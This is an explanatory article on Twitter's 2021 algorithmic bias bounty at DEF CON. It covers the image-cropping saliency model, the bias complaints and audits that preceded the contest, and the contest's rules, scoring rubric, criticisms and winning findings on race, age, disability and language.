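# Twitter's 2021 Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge at DEF CON

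## Twitter's cropping model, the complaints of 2020 and the company's own study

In August 2021 the social network Twitter (now X) paid outsiders to find harms in a machine-learning model that it had used to crop photos. It held the contest with the AI Village at the DEF CON hacker conference and billed it as the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. Bias bounties are modelled on the bug bounties of computer security, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, but they reward reports of unfair or harmful behaviour in AI systems. DEF CON is reputedly the oldest and largest hacker conference, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*, and the AI Village is the community of hackers and data scientists that runs the conference's AI programme.

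By then users had been complaining about the cropping model for almost a year. Twitter's own researchers had studied it, published their code and advised the company to stop using it.

### How the model cropped a photo

Twitter users post photos in all shapes, so the company cropped most of them to keep timeline previews a consistent size. At first its software centred the preview on the most prominent face it could detect, or on the middle of the photo if it detected none. The detector often missed faces and sometimes reported faces that were not there. In January 2018 the company announced a replacement, a saliency model, in *Smart Auto Cropping of Images*. The model predicts the parts of an image that people will look at first.

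The training data came from eye trackers, which record the pixels a person's gaze rests on. People tend to look at faces, text, animals, other objects and areas of high contrast. Large neural networks can learn to predict this well, but they were too slow to run on every upload. Twitter trained a smaller network to imitate their predictions, adding some third-party eye-tracking data, and then removed the parts of the smaller network that took a lot of computing time and contributed little. These two steps made cropping ten times faster.

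*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how the software then cropped each photo. It divided the image into a grid of points, and the model gave each point a saliency score. The software trimmed either the height or the width, never both, to fit the required shape while keeping the highest-scoring point in the frame. The second-highest point had no effect on the crop, however close its score. The software repeated this process for each shape that different devices needed. If the scores on the left and right halves of the image were almost symmetrical, it cropped to the centre instead. Some other automatic croppers use the whole map of scores, for instance by choosing the frame with the largest total.

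### The complaints of September 2020

Twitter's odd crops had drawn comment before 2020. Hackaday's *Community Testing Suggests Bias in Twitter's Cropping Algorithm* (2020) describes pictures of AI commentators from January 2019 in which the previews centred on the men's faces and the women's chests. The complaint that spread began on Friday, 18 September 2020, when Colin Madland, a white PhD student in Canada, posted screenshots of himself and a Black colleague to show that the video-call service Zoom was failing to detect the colleague's head. Twitter's preview showed only Madland. He reversed the sides and posted the image again, according to Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020), and the preview kept showing his face, according to Wired's *Twitter's Photo Crop Algorithm Favors White Faces and Women* (2021).

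The next day the programmer Tony Arcieri posted tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at the other. The previews showed McConnell. PetaPixel's *Twitter's Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) reports that users shared the post more than 76,000 times within two days. Some users blamed McConnell's red tie, so Arcieri swapped the ties' colours, which made no difference. Inverting the colours of the whole image did change the result. This suggests that light and dark mattered more than the clothing, though the test used only one pair of men.

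Twitter first responded through a spokesperson, Liz Kelley, who told Gizmodo (2020) that the company had tested the model for racial and gender bias before releasing it and had found no evidence of either, but that the users' examples called for more analysis. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), posted on 1 October, described the test. Staff had combined two faces from different groups in one image, in random order, and recorded which face received the higher saliency score. They ran 200 trials for each pairing: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. The company called its failure to publish this analysis earlier an oversight.

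One user's test had also failed to support the complaint. Vinay Prabhu, a researcher on algorithmic bias, posted 92 images made from the Chicago Face Database, a collection of standardised portraits, and the preview showed the Black face in 52 of them. He told VentureBeat (*Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*) that he might abandon a larger test because some people were already citing the 40 to 52 split as proof that the system was not racist.

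None of these tests was large enough to settle the matter. A model with no preference will still produce uneven counts by chance. If the true split is even, the 95% margin for *n* trials is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or about 10 percentage points for Prabhu's 92 trials, 7 for Twitter's 200 per pairing, and 1 for the 10,000 per pairing in Twitter's later study. Prabhu's result, 57% for the Black face, is therefore compatible with no preference. A test with 92 trials has a four-in-five chance of detecting a skew if the true rate is about 15 points from even. The required skew is about 10 points with 200 trials and about 1.4 with 10,000.

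The later study found an overall skew of 4 points between white and Black people. Twitter's earlier test had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a skew of that size, so the company could truthfully have reported finding no bias while running a biased model. Sample size may not fully explain the different results, though. The October post does not identify the photos that staff used, and the two sets may have differed in ways that affect the scores, such as background.

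### Who did the new study

The larger study came mostly from Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, or META (unrelated to the company Meta). The team's job was to assess "downstream or current unintentional harms" in the company's algorithms and help decide which to tackle first, according to Twitter's *Introducing responsible machine learning initiative*. META was part of Cortex, Twitter's central machine-learning organisation. Kyra Yee and Uthaipon (Tao) Tantipongpipat belonged to META. Their co-author Shubhanshu Mishra worked in a separate Twitter group that built models to understand the content of tweets.

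The director was Rumman Chowdhury, who had led responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture and then founded Parity AI, a start-up that helped companies audit their models. Twitter hired the Parity team after a few months, and The Next Web dates Chowdhury's appointment to February 2021. Jutta Williams, previously at Google and Facebook, became product lead. According to Tech Brew, both arrived while the cropping study was under way. In mid-April they signed the post that introduced the team's work. In Tech Brew's *A "building the plane as you fly it" moment* (2021), Chowdhury said that Twitter's willingness to act on the complaints had impressed her while she was in talks with the company.

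### What Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra measured

The study appeared in May 2021. Its test of fairness was demographic parity: when one of two people must be cropped out, the model should favour each group about equally often. Yee and colleagues write the failure of parity for group *a* against group *b* as

P(R=1 | A=a) / P(R=1 | A=b) ≤ 1 − ε

Here *A* is the person's group, *R*=1 means the highest saliency score falls on that person, and ε is the amount of inequality the analyst will tolerate.

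They collected photos of celebrities taken since 1950 from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, along with the race and gender listed there for each person. Four groups were large enough to use: 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side, ran the model on the result and noted which photo contained the highest score. They did this 10,000 times per pairing.

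The model favoured women over men in 58% of comparisons, and white people over Black people in 54%. It favoured white women over Black women 57% of the time, but white men over Black men only 52% of the time. The widest gap was between white women and Black men, where the model favoured the woman with probability 0.635. The parity ratio for that pair is 0.365/0.635, or 0.57, well short of equality. For Black men against white men the ratio is 0.92, which meets the parity test if the analyst allows a slack of 0.1.

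So users had been right about race. On gender, the model favored women, although Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) lists complaints that it favored men.

The paper gives a margin of error of one percentage point for these figures, but this covers only chance variation in repeated draws from a fixed collection of photos, not the choice of people in the collection. With 10,000 draws from 213 white women, each photo came up about 47 times, so a woman whose picture happened to have a bright face on a dark background would win repeatedly. In the worst case, where every photo either always wins or always loses, the 213 photos amount to only 213 observations and the margin grows to about 6.5 points. The 13.5-point gap between white women and Black men is still large enough to exceed the uncertainty in that case, but the 2-point gap between white and Black men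 is not, since the worst-case margin for the 606 white men alone is about 4 points.

In a second version of the experiment, Yee and colleagues ran the model on each photo separately, instead of joining the photos first, and compared the two top scores. The model still favoured women, but its preference for white women over Black women shrank, and among men its preference switched from white to Black. The race result therefore depended on what else was in the picture. The researchers suggest that light skin stood out more in the joined images because most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds. Consistent with this, the model had favoured Black faces more often in Prabhu's 92 images, which had a plain white background. Yee and colleagues call the explanation speculative and add that contrast would not excuse the disparity. They did not examine whether the eye-tracking data were skewed.

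They also blame the rule of cropping around the single highest-scoring point. Suppose two faces in a group photo score 0.51 and 0.49. Twitter's rule would always show the first person, whereas a system that chose at random in proportion to the scores would show each person about half the time. Every post of the photo would have the same preview, and because a few images account for a large share of what people see on Twitter, a tiny difference in score could decide which person the public associated with an event. They call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for the input that gives the highest value. They argue that this mechanism can cause bias, but left measuring the size of the effect to later work.

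### Crops that missed the head

Users had also complained that the model cropped photos of women to focus on their bodies, which raised the charge of a "male gaze", the depiction of women as sexual objects from the viewpoint of heterosexual men. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of men and 100 of women, choosing tall pictures, likely to show the whole body, in which the model had marked more than one salient region. At most 3 in 100 crops per gender missed the head, and those centred on things like a badge or the number on a sports jersey. Ten more photos per gender, chosen because they showed exposed skin, had a similar pattern. Twitter concluded that it had no evidence of objectification.

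An outside audit later that year, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, produced a very different figure. The researchers noticed that the Twitter previews users complained about mostly came from red-carpet events, where guests pose full-length in front of a wall of logos. They gathered 336 such photos of women from seven albums published by Disney's television arm, ran Twitter's code on them and labelled the crops by hand. In 138 photos (41%), the crop showed the body in the way users had described. Rates for individual albums ranged from 19% to 79%. Google's cropping tool did something similar in three of the photos, and Apple's in none.

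The difference is too large to be due to chance, since a count of 3 in 100 would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 9%. The two teams agree that text, logos and accessories could score higher than a face and draw the crop towards them, but they used different photos. Twitter's team sampled celebrity portraits in general and seldom saw the problem, whereas the auditors used photos from the setting that had prompted the complaints and saw it constantly. Neither figure is a rate for all the photos on Twitter. For a woman posting from an awards ceremony, the auditors' figure is a much better guide, and the company's statement that it had found no evidence was a poor answer to her. The auditors left open why Twitter's model was so much more sensitive to logos than its competitors' models.

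They also repeated the race and gender test with 3,000 pairs of Chicago portraits, 500 per pairing, laid out like the Obama and McConnell image with a white block between the faces. The model favored white women over Black women in 409 of 500 images (82%, compared with 57% in Twitter's study) and over Black men in 448 (90%, compared with 64%). It favored white men over Black men in 294 (59%). These results favored the same groups as Twitter's study, but by larger margins.

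These results are hard to reconcile with Prabhu's earlier count, which used portraits from the same database and pointed slightly the other way. Prabhu and colleagues warn that changing the image's proportions, lighting or background could transform the results, so anyone could "ethics-wash" the figures to suit a story decided in advance. Any single percentage, including Twitter's, therefore reflects how the photos were arranged as much as it reflects the model.

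In Computer Vision News (2022), Abeba Birhane, one of the auditors, still credited Twitter with opening up its data while Apple, Google and Facebook remained closed. But she said Twitter had left many questions about the data unanswered, and she wanted outside auditors to have routine access to companies' code.

### The case for giving up automatic cropping

Yee and colleagues thought the person posting a photo should choose the crop, and did not propose repairing the model until it passed the parity test. Their main worry was representational harm, the harm done by how a group is depicted or left out, as distinct from the loss of a job, loan or service. This harm can occur even when a model passes the parity test. The meaning of a crop that keeps the darker-skinned of two people depends on whether the tweet is about software engineers or criminals, and the model had no information about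 the tweet's subject. A preview of a woman's torso can demean her even if a jersey number caused the crop, because viewers don't know the cause. Both cases rest on the assumption that every photo has a best crop and that eye-tracking data can predict it, which the parity test does not check.

Twitter's researchers compared several replacements for the cropping model, and each had a drawback. Choosing the focal point at random in proportion to the model's scores would spread attention more evenly, but the same photo could look different each time. Averaging the scores might centre the crop on the empty space between two people. Letting users pick the point gives them full control but adds a step. Showing the whole photo needs no model, but very long or wide images become hard to read. The researchers preferred to remove cropping wherever possible. They wanted user studies before anyone settled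 the details, and they acknowledged that automatic cropping might suit places with smaller audiences and less sensitive material.

In October 2020 Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping, and in March 2021 it began testing full-size previews. Engadget's *Twitter is rolling out full-size image previews on mobile today* (2021) reports that on 5 May the company introduced them for single-photo tweets for all users of its iPhone and Android apps. Unusually tall or wide pictures were simply cropped to the centre. Twitter kept using the saliency model on its website, for tweets with several photos and for thumbnails, and the model was still partly in use when the contest opened at the end of July. The website stopped cropping previews automatically on 10 November 2021, according to Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* (2021), though tweets embedded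 in other sites still showed cropped images.

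## How the contest was set up, scored and judged

The idea of paying outsiders to find unfair algorithms was about three years old when Twitter adopted it. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) identifies two articles that proposed it in 2018. Amit Elazari, a legal scholar at Berkeley, argued for it in a set of slides, *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty* (2018). The slides quote Facebook's terms of service, which barred users from collecting data automatically, giving false personal information or opening a second account. Outside testers often need to do these things to compare how an algorithm treats different people, so a company's permission can matter to them as much as payment.

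In 2020 a group of AI researchers also argued, in a passage Tech Monitor quotes, that users who could report a problem to a company and get paid for it might do so "instead of seeking recourse in the court of public opinion". Twitter's users complained publicly about its image cropping the same year.

Rumman Chowdhury thought of holding a bias bounty while attending DEF CON in 2018, according to Tech Brew. In Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, she said Twitter was the first employer both visible enough to hold one and ambitious enough to pay for it. She said companies tend to answer the loudest complaints, while groups with no contacts at a platform go unheard. Kyra Yee thought the May 2021 study had oversimplified race by comparing only Black and white people, and she also wanted the public to have a formal way to raise problems her team had missed. For example, the team had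 received questions about caste bias, which software developers in California might never notice, according to The Verge's *After accusations, Twitter will pay hackers to find biases*.

Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief technology officer, approved the plan. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, tweeted his support after meeting Chowdhury and Jutta Williams. By then it was mid-June. The AI Village needed a firm answer by 16 July and the conference was in the first week of August, which gave the META team about four weeks to prepare. It had to settle a contract with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, and write terms that let people enter from any country. Some colleagues worried about trade secrets, but Twitter had already published the cropping code, and Agrawal's backing helped clear other delays.

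### The rules

Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter between 30 July and 6 August 2021, whether or not they attended DEF CON. Twitter (2021) announced the contest as a one-off, separate from its security bug bounty, where staff would close any report about bias as "Not Applicable".

Entrants received the saliency model and the cropping code. They could build on the May study but had to add something substantially new. According to Kucenko and colleagues, each entry consisted of a written file and a GitHub link to the code and data that the judges needed to reproduce the result. In the file, entrants described the harm, explained why it mattered, gave quantitative and qualitative evidence, and suggested a grade for their own work. Entrants could publish their findings after a set delay without asking Twitter's permission.

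First place paid $3,500, second place $1,000 and third place $500. The most innovative entry and the most generalisable entry each won $1,000, bringing the total prize money to $7,000.

Twitter chose four judges:

- Ariel Herbert-Voss, a research scientist at OpenAI and co-founder of the AI Village
- Matt Mitchell, a technology fellow at the Ford Foundation and founder of the cryptography non-profit CryptoHarlem
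- Peiter "Mudge" Zatko, a veteran hacker and Twitter's head of security
- Patrick Hall, principal scientist at bnh.ai, a law firm that specialises in AI

Zatko worked for Twitter, whose model was being tested, so the panel was not fully independent. Hall thought such contests were overdue. Fortune's *Why Microsoft and Twitter are turning to bug bounties* (2021) quotes him warning companies that if they had found no bugs in their AI, "someone you don't know might be exploiting them".

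### How the rubric worked

Chowdhury told Tech Brew (2021) that the rubric was the hardest part of the work. Researchers had written many taxonomies of algorithmic harm, but she found very little work that listed harms separately and put a value on each. Security bounties avoid this problem, as Yee pointed out, because a hacker either can break in or can't. People disagree, however, about what is harmful or fair. The META team consulted Twitter's legal and risk staff on the rubric, along with the four judges who would apply it.

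Entrants first classified the harm they were reporting as unintentional or intentional. An unintentional harm could arise when a well-meaning user posted an ordinary photo, while an intentional one required someone to design an image that exploited the cropping. Each harm then received base points, with denigration, stereotyping and under-representation scoring higher than reputational, psychological or economic harm, and unintentional harms scoring higher than intentional ones. Bogdan Kulynych, who won first prize, said in *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms?* that the list of harms was nuanced and went beyond traditional notions of bias.

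Multipliers then adjusted the base points. Kucenko and colleagues explain what each multiplier measured, but not its numerical values or how Twitter combined the multipliers. Two entrants published self-assessments that provide much of this missing information. Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, looked for bias by household income, and mattjdavis, in *Language bias in an image cropping algorithm*, compared written languages.

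| Multiplier | What earned a higher value | Verő | mattjdavis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | More severe harm, and evidence across several identities, such as race and gender | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Affected users | More people affected | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Likelihood (unintentional harms only) | Greater chance of the harm occurring | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Exploitability (intentional harms only) | Less skill and effort needed for an attack | – | – |
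| Justification | Stronger case that the harm matters, with well-chosen methods | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Clarity | More conclusive demonstration of the harm | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Creativity | More original approach | no figure | none |
| Sum | | 6.3 | 6.2 |

Both entrants added the multipliers together and multiplied the base points by the sum, which is good evidence that Twitter intended this. Verő added the base points for four types of harm, whereas mattjdavis calculated a separate total for each of two types, 93 for erasure and 124 for "ex-nomination" (treating one group as the human norm). These totals imply base scores of 15 and 20.

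### One entry, scored by its author

Anita Verő, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used photos from Dollar Street, a project that documents homes around the world and labels each picture with the household's income. She took the 31 topics with the most usable photos, such as floors, soap and toothbrushes. Within each topic, she labelled the quarter of photos from the lowest-income households "cheap" and the quarter from the highest-income households "expensive", and dropped the rest. She then compared random pairs with the method Yee and colleagues had used for celebrities.

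The model tended to favour the poorer household's photo when the topic was a room or surface, such as a ceiling or wall, and the richer household's photo when it was a small object, such as detergent or toothpaste. Verő, who had expected the model to favour wealth, suggested that it favoured the poorer rooms because of their clutter and the richer households' goods because of shine, logos and full shelves. She argued that such crops could stereotype both groups and misrepresent poorer people's homes.

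She estimated her own score, giving herself 20 points for stereotyping, 15 for erasure, 20 for under-representation and 8 for reputational harm, for a base score of 63. Her total was 63 × (1.2 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.0 + 1.5) = 396.9, plus whatever the judges might add for creativity.

Her reading mostly fits the official rubric as Kucenko and colleagues describe it. She classed the harm as unintentional, so she used the likelihood multiplier and left out exploitability, and she ranked the types of harm in the right order. Her clarity score looks generous, though. She gave herself 1.5, reasoning that anyone could reproduce the work, but the rules asked for the data, and Dollar Street had given her the photos on condition that she did not share them.

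Adding up four types of harm affected her total far more. If she had counted only one 20-point harm, as mattjdavis did, her total would have been 126, less than a third of her figure. If the judges accepted her method, an entrant could raise a score by listing the same evidence under more types of harm.

Verő's numbers can also be used to test an objection from the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation that studies harm from AI. Its research director, Sasha Costanza-Chock, praised Twitter for rewarding entrants who explained the social context of a harm or showed that it affected several marginalised groups. But Costanza-Chock objected to giving extra points for the number of people affected, because small groups often suffer the worst harms. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, said the rule would discourage research on trans people.

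If Verő's finding had concerned a small group and her multiplier for affected users had been 1.0 instead of 1.3, her total would have dropped by about 5%, to 378. Harm to a small group may also occur less often, and lowering the likelihood multiplier to 1.0 as well would have brought the loss to about 10%. Twitter added the factors together. If it had multiplied them, the lower multiplier for affected users alone would have reduced her total by 23%.

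The objection is right about the direction of the incentive, but adding the multipliers kept the penalty small. Lowering Verő's clarity score from 1.5 to 1.0 would have reduced her overall score by more, about 8%. A small penalty can still decide a close contest. If both entrants counted a single 20-point harm, Verő would lead mattjdavis by 126 to 124, but the lower multiplier for affected users would drop her to 120.

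One winning entry dealt with people in wheelchairs, so the rule did not shut out work on minorities. Its effect on what people chose to study is harder to judge, because nobody can count the entries they decided not to write. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) describes a workshop on queer people's views of bias bounties, where participants also worried that companies would give little attention to harms against queer users because they are a minority.

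### The weekend of grading

When Williams went to sleep on Friday, 6 August, a few hours before the deadline, Twitter had received eight entries. By morning it had four times as many, or about 32. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, counted about 30 entrants, of whom five won and the rest received nothing.

The META team had less than 48 hours to read, analyse and grade about 30 entries, which must have left little time to rerun the code for each one. Staff put their assessments into a spreadsheet and passed the entries to the judges, who debated the results and disagreed with one another. Some META staff were also passionate about entries that were not going to win. The organisers therefore created a category of honourable mentions on the spot, for entries that had scored too low under their own rubric but contained important findings.

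Twitter announced the winners but did not publish their scores. The Algorithmic Justice League criticised this in a report on bug bounties for algorithmic harm, published in January 2022 according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022). Kucenko and colleagues write that the League called the decision "a missed opportunity for transparency" and thought it would make other organisations less likely to adopt the rubric. The League also wanted clearer definitions and a better justification for the weight Twitter gave each harm.

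Some entrants learned where they placed, but a rank does not show how the judges reached it. Gupta, Singh and Golbin report in *Twitter Bias Hackathon* that their team from the consultancy PwC came ninth with a study of about 5,000 Olympic photos. Chowdhury hoped that other industries would borrow the public rubric, but two entrants counted harms differently under it, and the difference could more than triple a score. A few published scoresheets would have settled which entrant was right.

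### Pay and credit

The prizes drew complaints as soon as Twitter announced them, and some users said the top prize needed another zero. The Verge compared the top prize with Twitter's security bounties, which paid $7,700 for a flaw that let an attacker take over someone's account. That was more than all five bias prizes combined. David Barnard-Wills of the consultancy Trilateral Research told Tech Monitor that paying people less to find a bias than to build an algorithm would create a structural imbalance in the industry.

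Chowdhury responded to the criticism in an interview, *Twitter wants bounty hunters to help fix its image-cropping algorithm* (McCarty Carino, 2021). She said that people in the field usually did this work for nothing and that "it's greater than zero, so we're proud of that". The comparison with unpaid volunteers is fair, but it does not explain why Twitter valued security flaws so much more highly. AlgorithmWatch's explanation was that regulation and money give companies clear reasons to fix security flaws, whereas the people harmed by biased algorithms are not paying customers and regulators rarely enforce the rules on their behalf.

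The contest gave no reward or recognition to the users who had first complained about the cropping, an omission the Algorithmic Justice League also criticised. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), a study of how ordinary users uncover harmful algorithms, observes that entrants drew directly on what those users had noticed and suspected. Security bounties generally don't pay for rediscovering a known flaw either, but the first person to report it can collect the money. The first reports about the cropping came before the contest existed, and those users could not simply resubmit them because entries had to contain new findings. Chowdhury recognised the general problem, telling Tech Brew that companies were "essentially getting free labor" from users who found such faults.

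Entrants also had to submit working code, so they needed technical skills or a colleague who had them. *Everyday algorithm auditing* warns that this dependence on expertise limits who can take part, and Barnard-Wills thought the language of hacking might put off the communities that biased systems harm. Two of the organisers later reported that some participants had no background in machine learning. The four winners whose occupations Kucenko and colleagues could identify were a computer science student, a company, an electrical engineer who also researched human rights, and a machine-learning engineer.

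### The choice of target and the depth of access

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch praised the experiment but called its target a "relatively unimportant algorithm". Twitter kept the systems that ranked users' timelines and targeted advertisements closed, although they affected people far more. The Algorithmic Justice League also considered the cropping model a low-risk choice. Its faults were already public, Twitter had partly retired it, and Twitter had few secrets left to protect because the code was open.

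The organisers' own account supports much of this, since the published code had helped them reassure colleagues about trade secrets. But the model was not trivial, as Twitter had used it on photos seen by about 200 million daily users and had not yet fully retired it. Starting with a system the company had already studied also made practical sense. Andrew Cormack, who had run a computer security response team for British universities, told Tech Monitor that organisations should complete internal and third-party checks before offering a bounty. A first contest on a familiar model was a reasonable trial of the method, but it provided little evidence that Twitter would allow the same scrutiny of a system it depended on. AlgorithmWatch concluded that such programmes could be a way forward "if regulators step in".

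Paola Lopez, who analysed the episode as a struggle over power, argued that even the access to the cropping model was too shallow. Entrants could feed in images and get a map of the saliency scores, the highest score and the resulting crop, but could not see how the model produced them. In a passage that Kucenko and colleagues quote, Lopez writes that this let Twitter "claim transparency, yet not grant meaningful access to the inner workings". Lopez also argued that Twitter gained a lot of knowledge from people it mostly did not pay, and that the contest helped the company regain its standing in the debate about bias.

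Kucenko and colleagues nevertheless classify the contest as "open box", meaning that testers received more than the public product, such as source code or documentation. Both descriptions hold, because they concern different kinds of access. Entrants could run the model on their own computers and make thousands of controlled comparisons without uploading photos to Twitter, which was enough to show that it favoured one group over another. Finding out why was much harder, because Twitter offered the model and the cropping code in its announcement but did not mention the eye-tracking data used to train the model. Entrants who suspected that the bias came from the people whose gaze was recorded had no direct way to check.

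## What the entries found

Bogdan Kulynych, a PhD student in security and privacy at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize. Kulynych showed that small cosmetic changes to a face could raise its saliency score, and published the code on GitHub. Using artificial faces avoided a weakness of Twitter's May 2021 study, in which the celebrity photos differed in much more than the person's race and gender.

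### Many versions of one face

According to The Verge's *Twitter's photo-cropping algorithm prefers young, beautiful, and light-skinned faces*, Kulynych made the portraits with StyleGAN2, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Changing the numbers slightly produces a slightly different face, so a researcher can make a near-copy of an artificial person with lighter skin or a narrower jaw while the pose and background barely change.

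If an edited near-copy of a photo gets a higher saliency score than the original, the edit must have caused the rise. With photos of two different people, any difference between the pictures could be the cause, and only a large collection of photos can average those differences out. Even a large collection fails if the differences are systematic between groups, for instance if photographers tend to light one group differently.

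A researcher can use the generator to change a chosen trait by a fixed amount and see how the score changes. Alternatively, a program can adjust the numbers to raise the score, and the researcher can then look at how the face has changed. The Verge describes Kulynych varying skin colour, slimness and masculine or feminine features and then testing the variants, which sounds like the first method.

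His own wording suggests that he used a search to find faces that scored higher. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* quotes his statement that in a quarter of cases, making the face more stereotypically feminine, "as perceived by the coder", raised the score. A coder here is a person who looks at results and sorts them into categories. He would not have needed one if he had set the femininity of each face himself. ZDNet likewise reports that he ended up with a set of faces that had all reached "maximum saliency".

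### What the percentages measure

In 37% of cases, the most widely quoted figure, the change that raised the score made the skin lighter, warmer, more saturated or higher in contrast. The change made features more feminine in 25% of cases, and made the face younger in 18% and slimmer in 18%. Kulynych concluded that the model favoured people who looked slim and young, with light or warm skin, smooth skin texture and stereotypically feminine features.

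If he searched for the changes, the 37% means that a coder saw lighter or warmer skin in 37% of the faces after the search had raised their scores. It is not the chance that lightening a face's skin will raise its score. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the search made skin darker. A split of 37% lighter to 5% darker would be strong evidence of a preference, while 37% to 30% would be weak evidence. ZDNet and HotHardware give no figures for darker, older, heavier or more masculine faces.

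They also leave out the number of faces. If the decimals were dropped, the percentages could come from as few as 16 faces (6 of 16 is 37.5%, 4 is 25% and 3 is 18.75%), though the real number may have been larger. With 16 faces, the 95% margin would run from about 18% to 61% around the 37%, and from about 7% to 43% around the 18%. The order of the traits would then mean very little, and the figures don't establish that skin colour mattered twice as much as weight.

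### How far the winning result holds

Kulynych wrote that his edits left the rest of the face "relatively unchanged", which is hard to achieve with StyleGAN2. Pernuš, Štruc and Dobrišek (2023), in *MaskFaceGAN*, describe a known problem in face editing, where changing one attribute often alters others. Making a face younger may also smooth its skin, and making it more feminine may add lipstick or longer hair. Kulynych described the score as rising through a combination of changes. The model might therefore respond to the contrast of red lips against pale skin rather than to femininity itself. The effect on women and men in real photos could be much the same, but the explanation and remedy would be different.

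The generator is also biased. The standard StyleGAN2 face model was trained on about 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr and can only produce variations on them. If small changes to a typical generated face tend to make it younger or paler, a search will find young, pale faces even when age and skin colour don't affect the saliency model's scores. A simple control would be to mix the edits that raised the score with random edits of the same size and have someone label them without knowing which are which. If the saliency model scores lighter skin higher, the edits that raised the score should lighten skin more often than the random edits do.

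A higher score does not always change the crop. In a photo of two people, raising the lower score by 0.03 moves the crop to that person if the gap was 0.02, but not if it was 0.20. In a portrait of one person, the face usually has the highest score already, so raising it further would not move the crop.

Scores from separate pictures poorly predict which face the algorithm will keep when two appear together. When Yee and colleagues scored their celebrity photos one at a time instead of side by side, the preference among men switched from white to Black. Kulynych's result has the same weakness unless he also tested the faces in pairs, because StyleGAN2 produces single portraits. Placing each original beside its edited version, in both orders, and counting which face the crop kept would show whether the edits changed the algorithm's choice.

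Other work supports part of Kulynych's conclusion. Yee and colleagues and Prabhu and colleagues both found that the model favoured women and white people when given two real photos. The runner-up found a bias against white hair, which fits a preference for youth. None of the other winners tested body weight, so the claim about slimness rests on Kulynych's generated faces and is the least secure part of his conclusion.

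Twitter presented the entry as a finding about beauty filters, the phone effects that smooth skin and slim faces. The Verge reports that at DEF CON, Rumman Chowdhury suggested the bias arises because people design filters to match their idea of beauty, and the results end up training the models. The entry cannot support that explanation, because Kulynych measured the model's output, and Twitter had trained the model on records of where people looked. Finding out whether those people looked longer at conventionally attractive faces would require the eye-tracking data.

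Kulynych put his entry together in one week. He told ZDNet that working that fast left room for a false positive, and he advised future organisers that a good submission needed more time. In The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), he said that there was "not enough time for rigor" and that his submission had plenty of limitations. He still thought it was worth giving up some rigor, because a bounty could bring a suspected harm to light years before anyone had collected rigorous proof.

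That is a reasonable defence if someone follows up the early reports. But much of the press coverage left out the caution. The BBC's headline, *Twitter algorithm prefers slimmer, younger, light-skinned faces*, states the result as fact.

### Grey hair and wheelchairs

HALT AI won second prize. In *New U of T initiative to assess bias in AI systems*, Tierney (2021) describes it as a University of Toronto service that tests AI systems for bias by gender, age, race and other traits. Parham Aarabi, an engineering professor there, led the initiative, which the university had announced about five weeks before the contest opened.

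Aarabi's team edited photos to lighten people's hair. Wagner reports in *Hackathon Points to More Biases in Twitter Algorithm* that the lighter they made it, the less often the model chose that person. When a photo showed several faces, the model almost never picked someone with white hair as the most salient.

The graded effect is good evidence because it is hard to explain as an accident of the photos. It shows a response to the lightness of hair, though the team presented it as a bias against older people. Lightened hair may stand out less against a pale wall. If so, blond people of any age would also lose out, and comparing blond with grey hair would separate the two explanations. Older people would lose out either way, because most white-haired people are old.

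HALT AI also looked at people in wheelchairs. The Register's *Twitter's AI image-crop algo is biased towards people who look younger, skinnier* (2021) explains that the model was more likely to crop out people who sat lower in the picture than to crop out people standing upright. Wagner credits a different entry with this result, but Twitter's award notice, reproduced in Leow's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People* (2021), credits HALT AI and describes the cause as "spatial gaze biases".

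If height in the frame explains the result, the model was not reacting to the wheelchair, and it could disadvantage children or other seated people in the same way. Wheelchair users would still be disadvantaged, because their faces are nearly always lower than those of standing friends in a group photo. A parity test that compared portraits of disabled and non-disabled people at the same height would miss the problem. Yee and colleagues had joined their celebrity photos side by side, so they had no reason to look for it.

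Entrants also saw the model pass over people in headscarves, according to *Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* (Collier, 2021). The headline presents this as discrimination against Muslims, but people wear headscarves for other reasons. A scarf also covers the hair and changes the outline of the head, so a fair test would include hats and hoods.

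### Arabic and Latin script

Roya Pakzad, founder of Taraaz, a non-profit that works on technology and human rights, won third prize. She translated the text of English memes into Arabic and gave the saliency model images that contained both versions. The model regularly cropped to the English. Twitter said her entry showed how this could affect linguistic diversity online.

Memes are a sensible choice because people post them and their meaning often depends on the words. If a crop removes the Arabic half of a bilingual image, Arabic readers may not be able to read the preview. But an Arabic sentence may also be shorter than its English translation, with thinner strokes or smaller letters in the same font size, and any of these differences could lower the score. Two languages are also too few to tell whether the model favoured English, the Latin alphabet or just bigger blocks of text.

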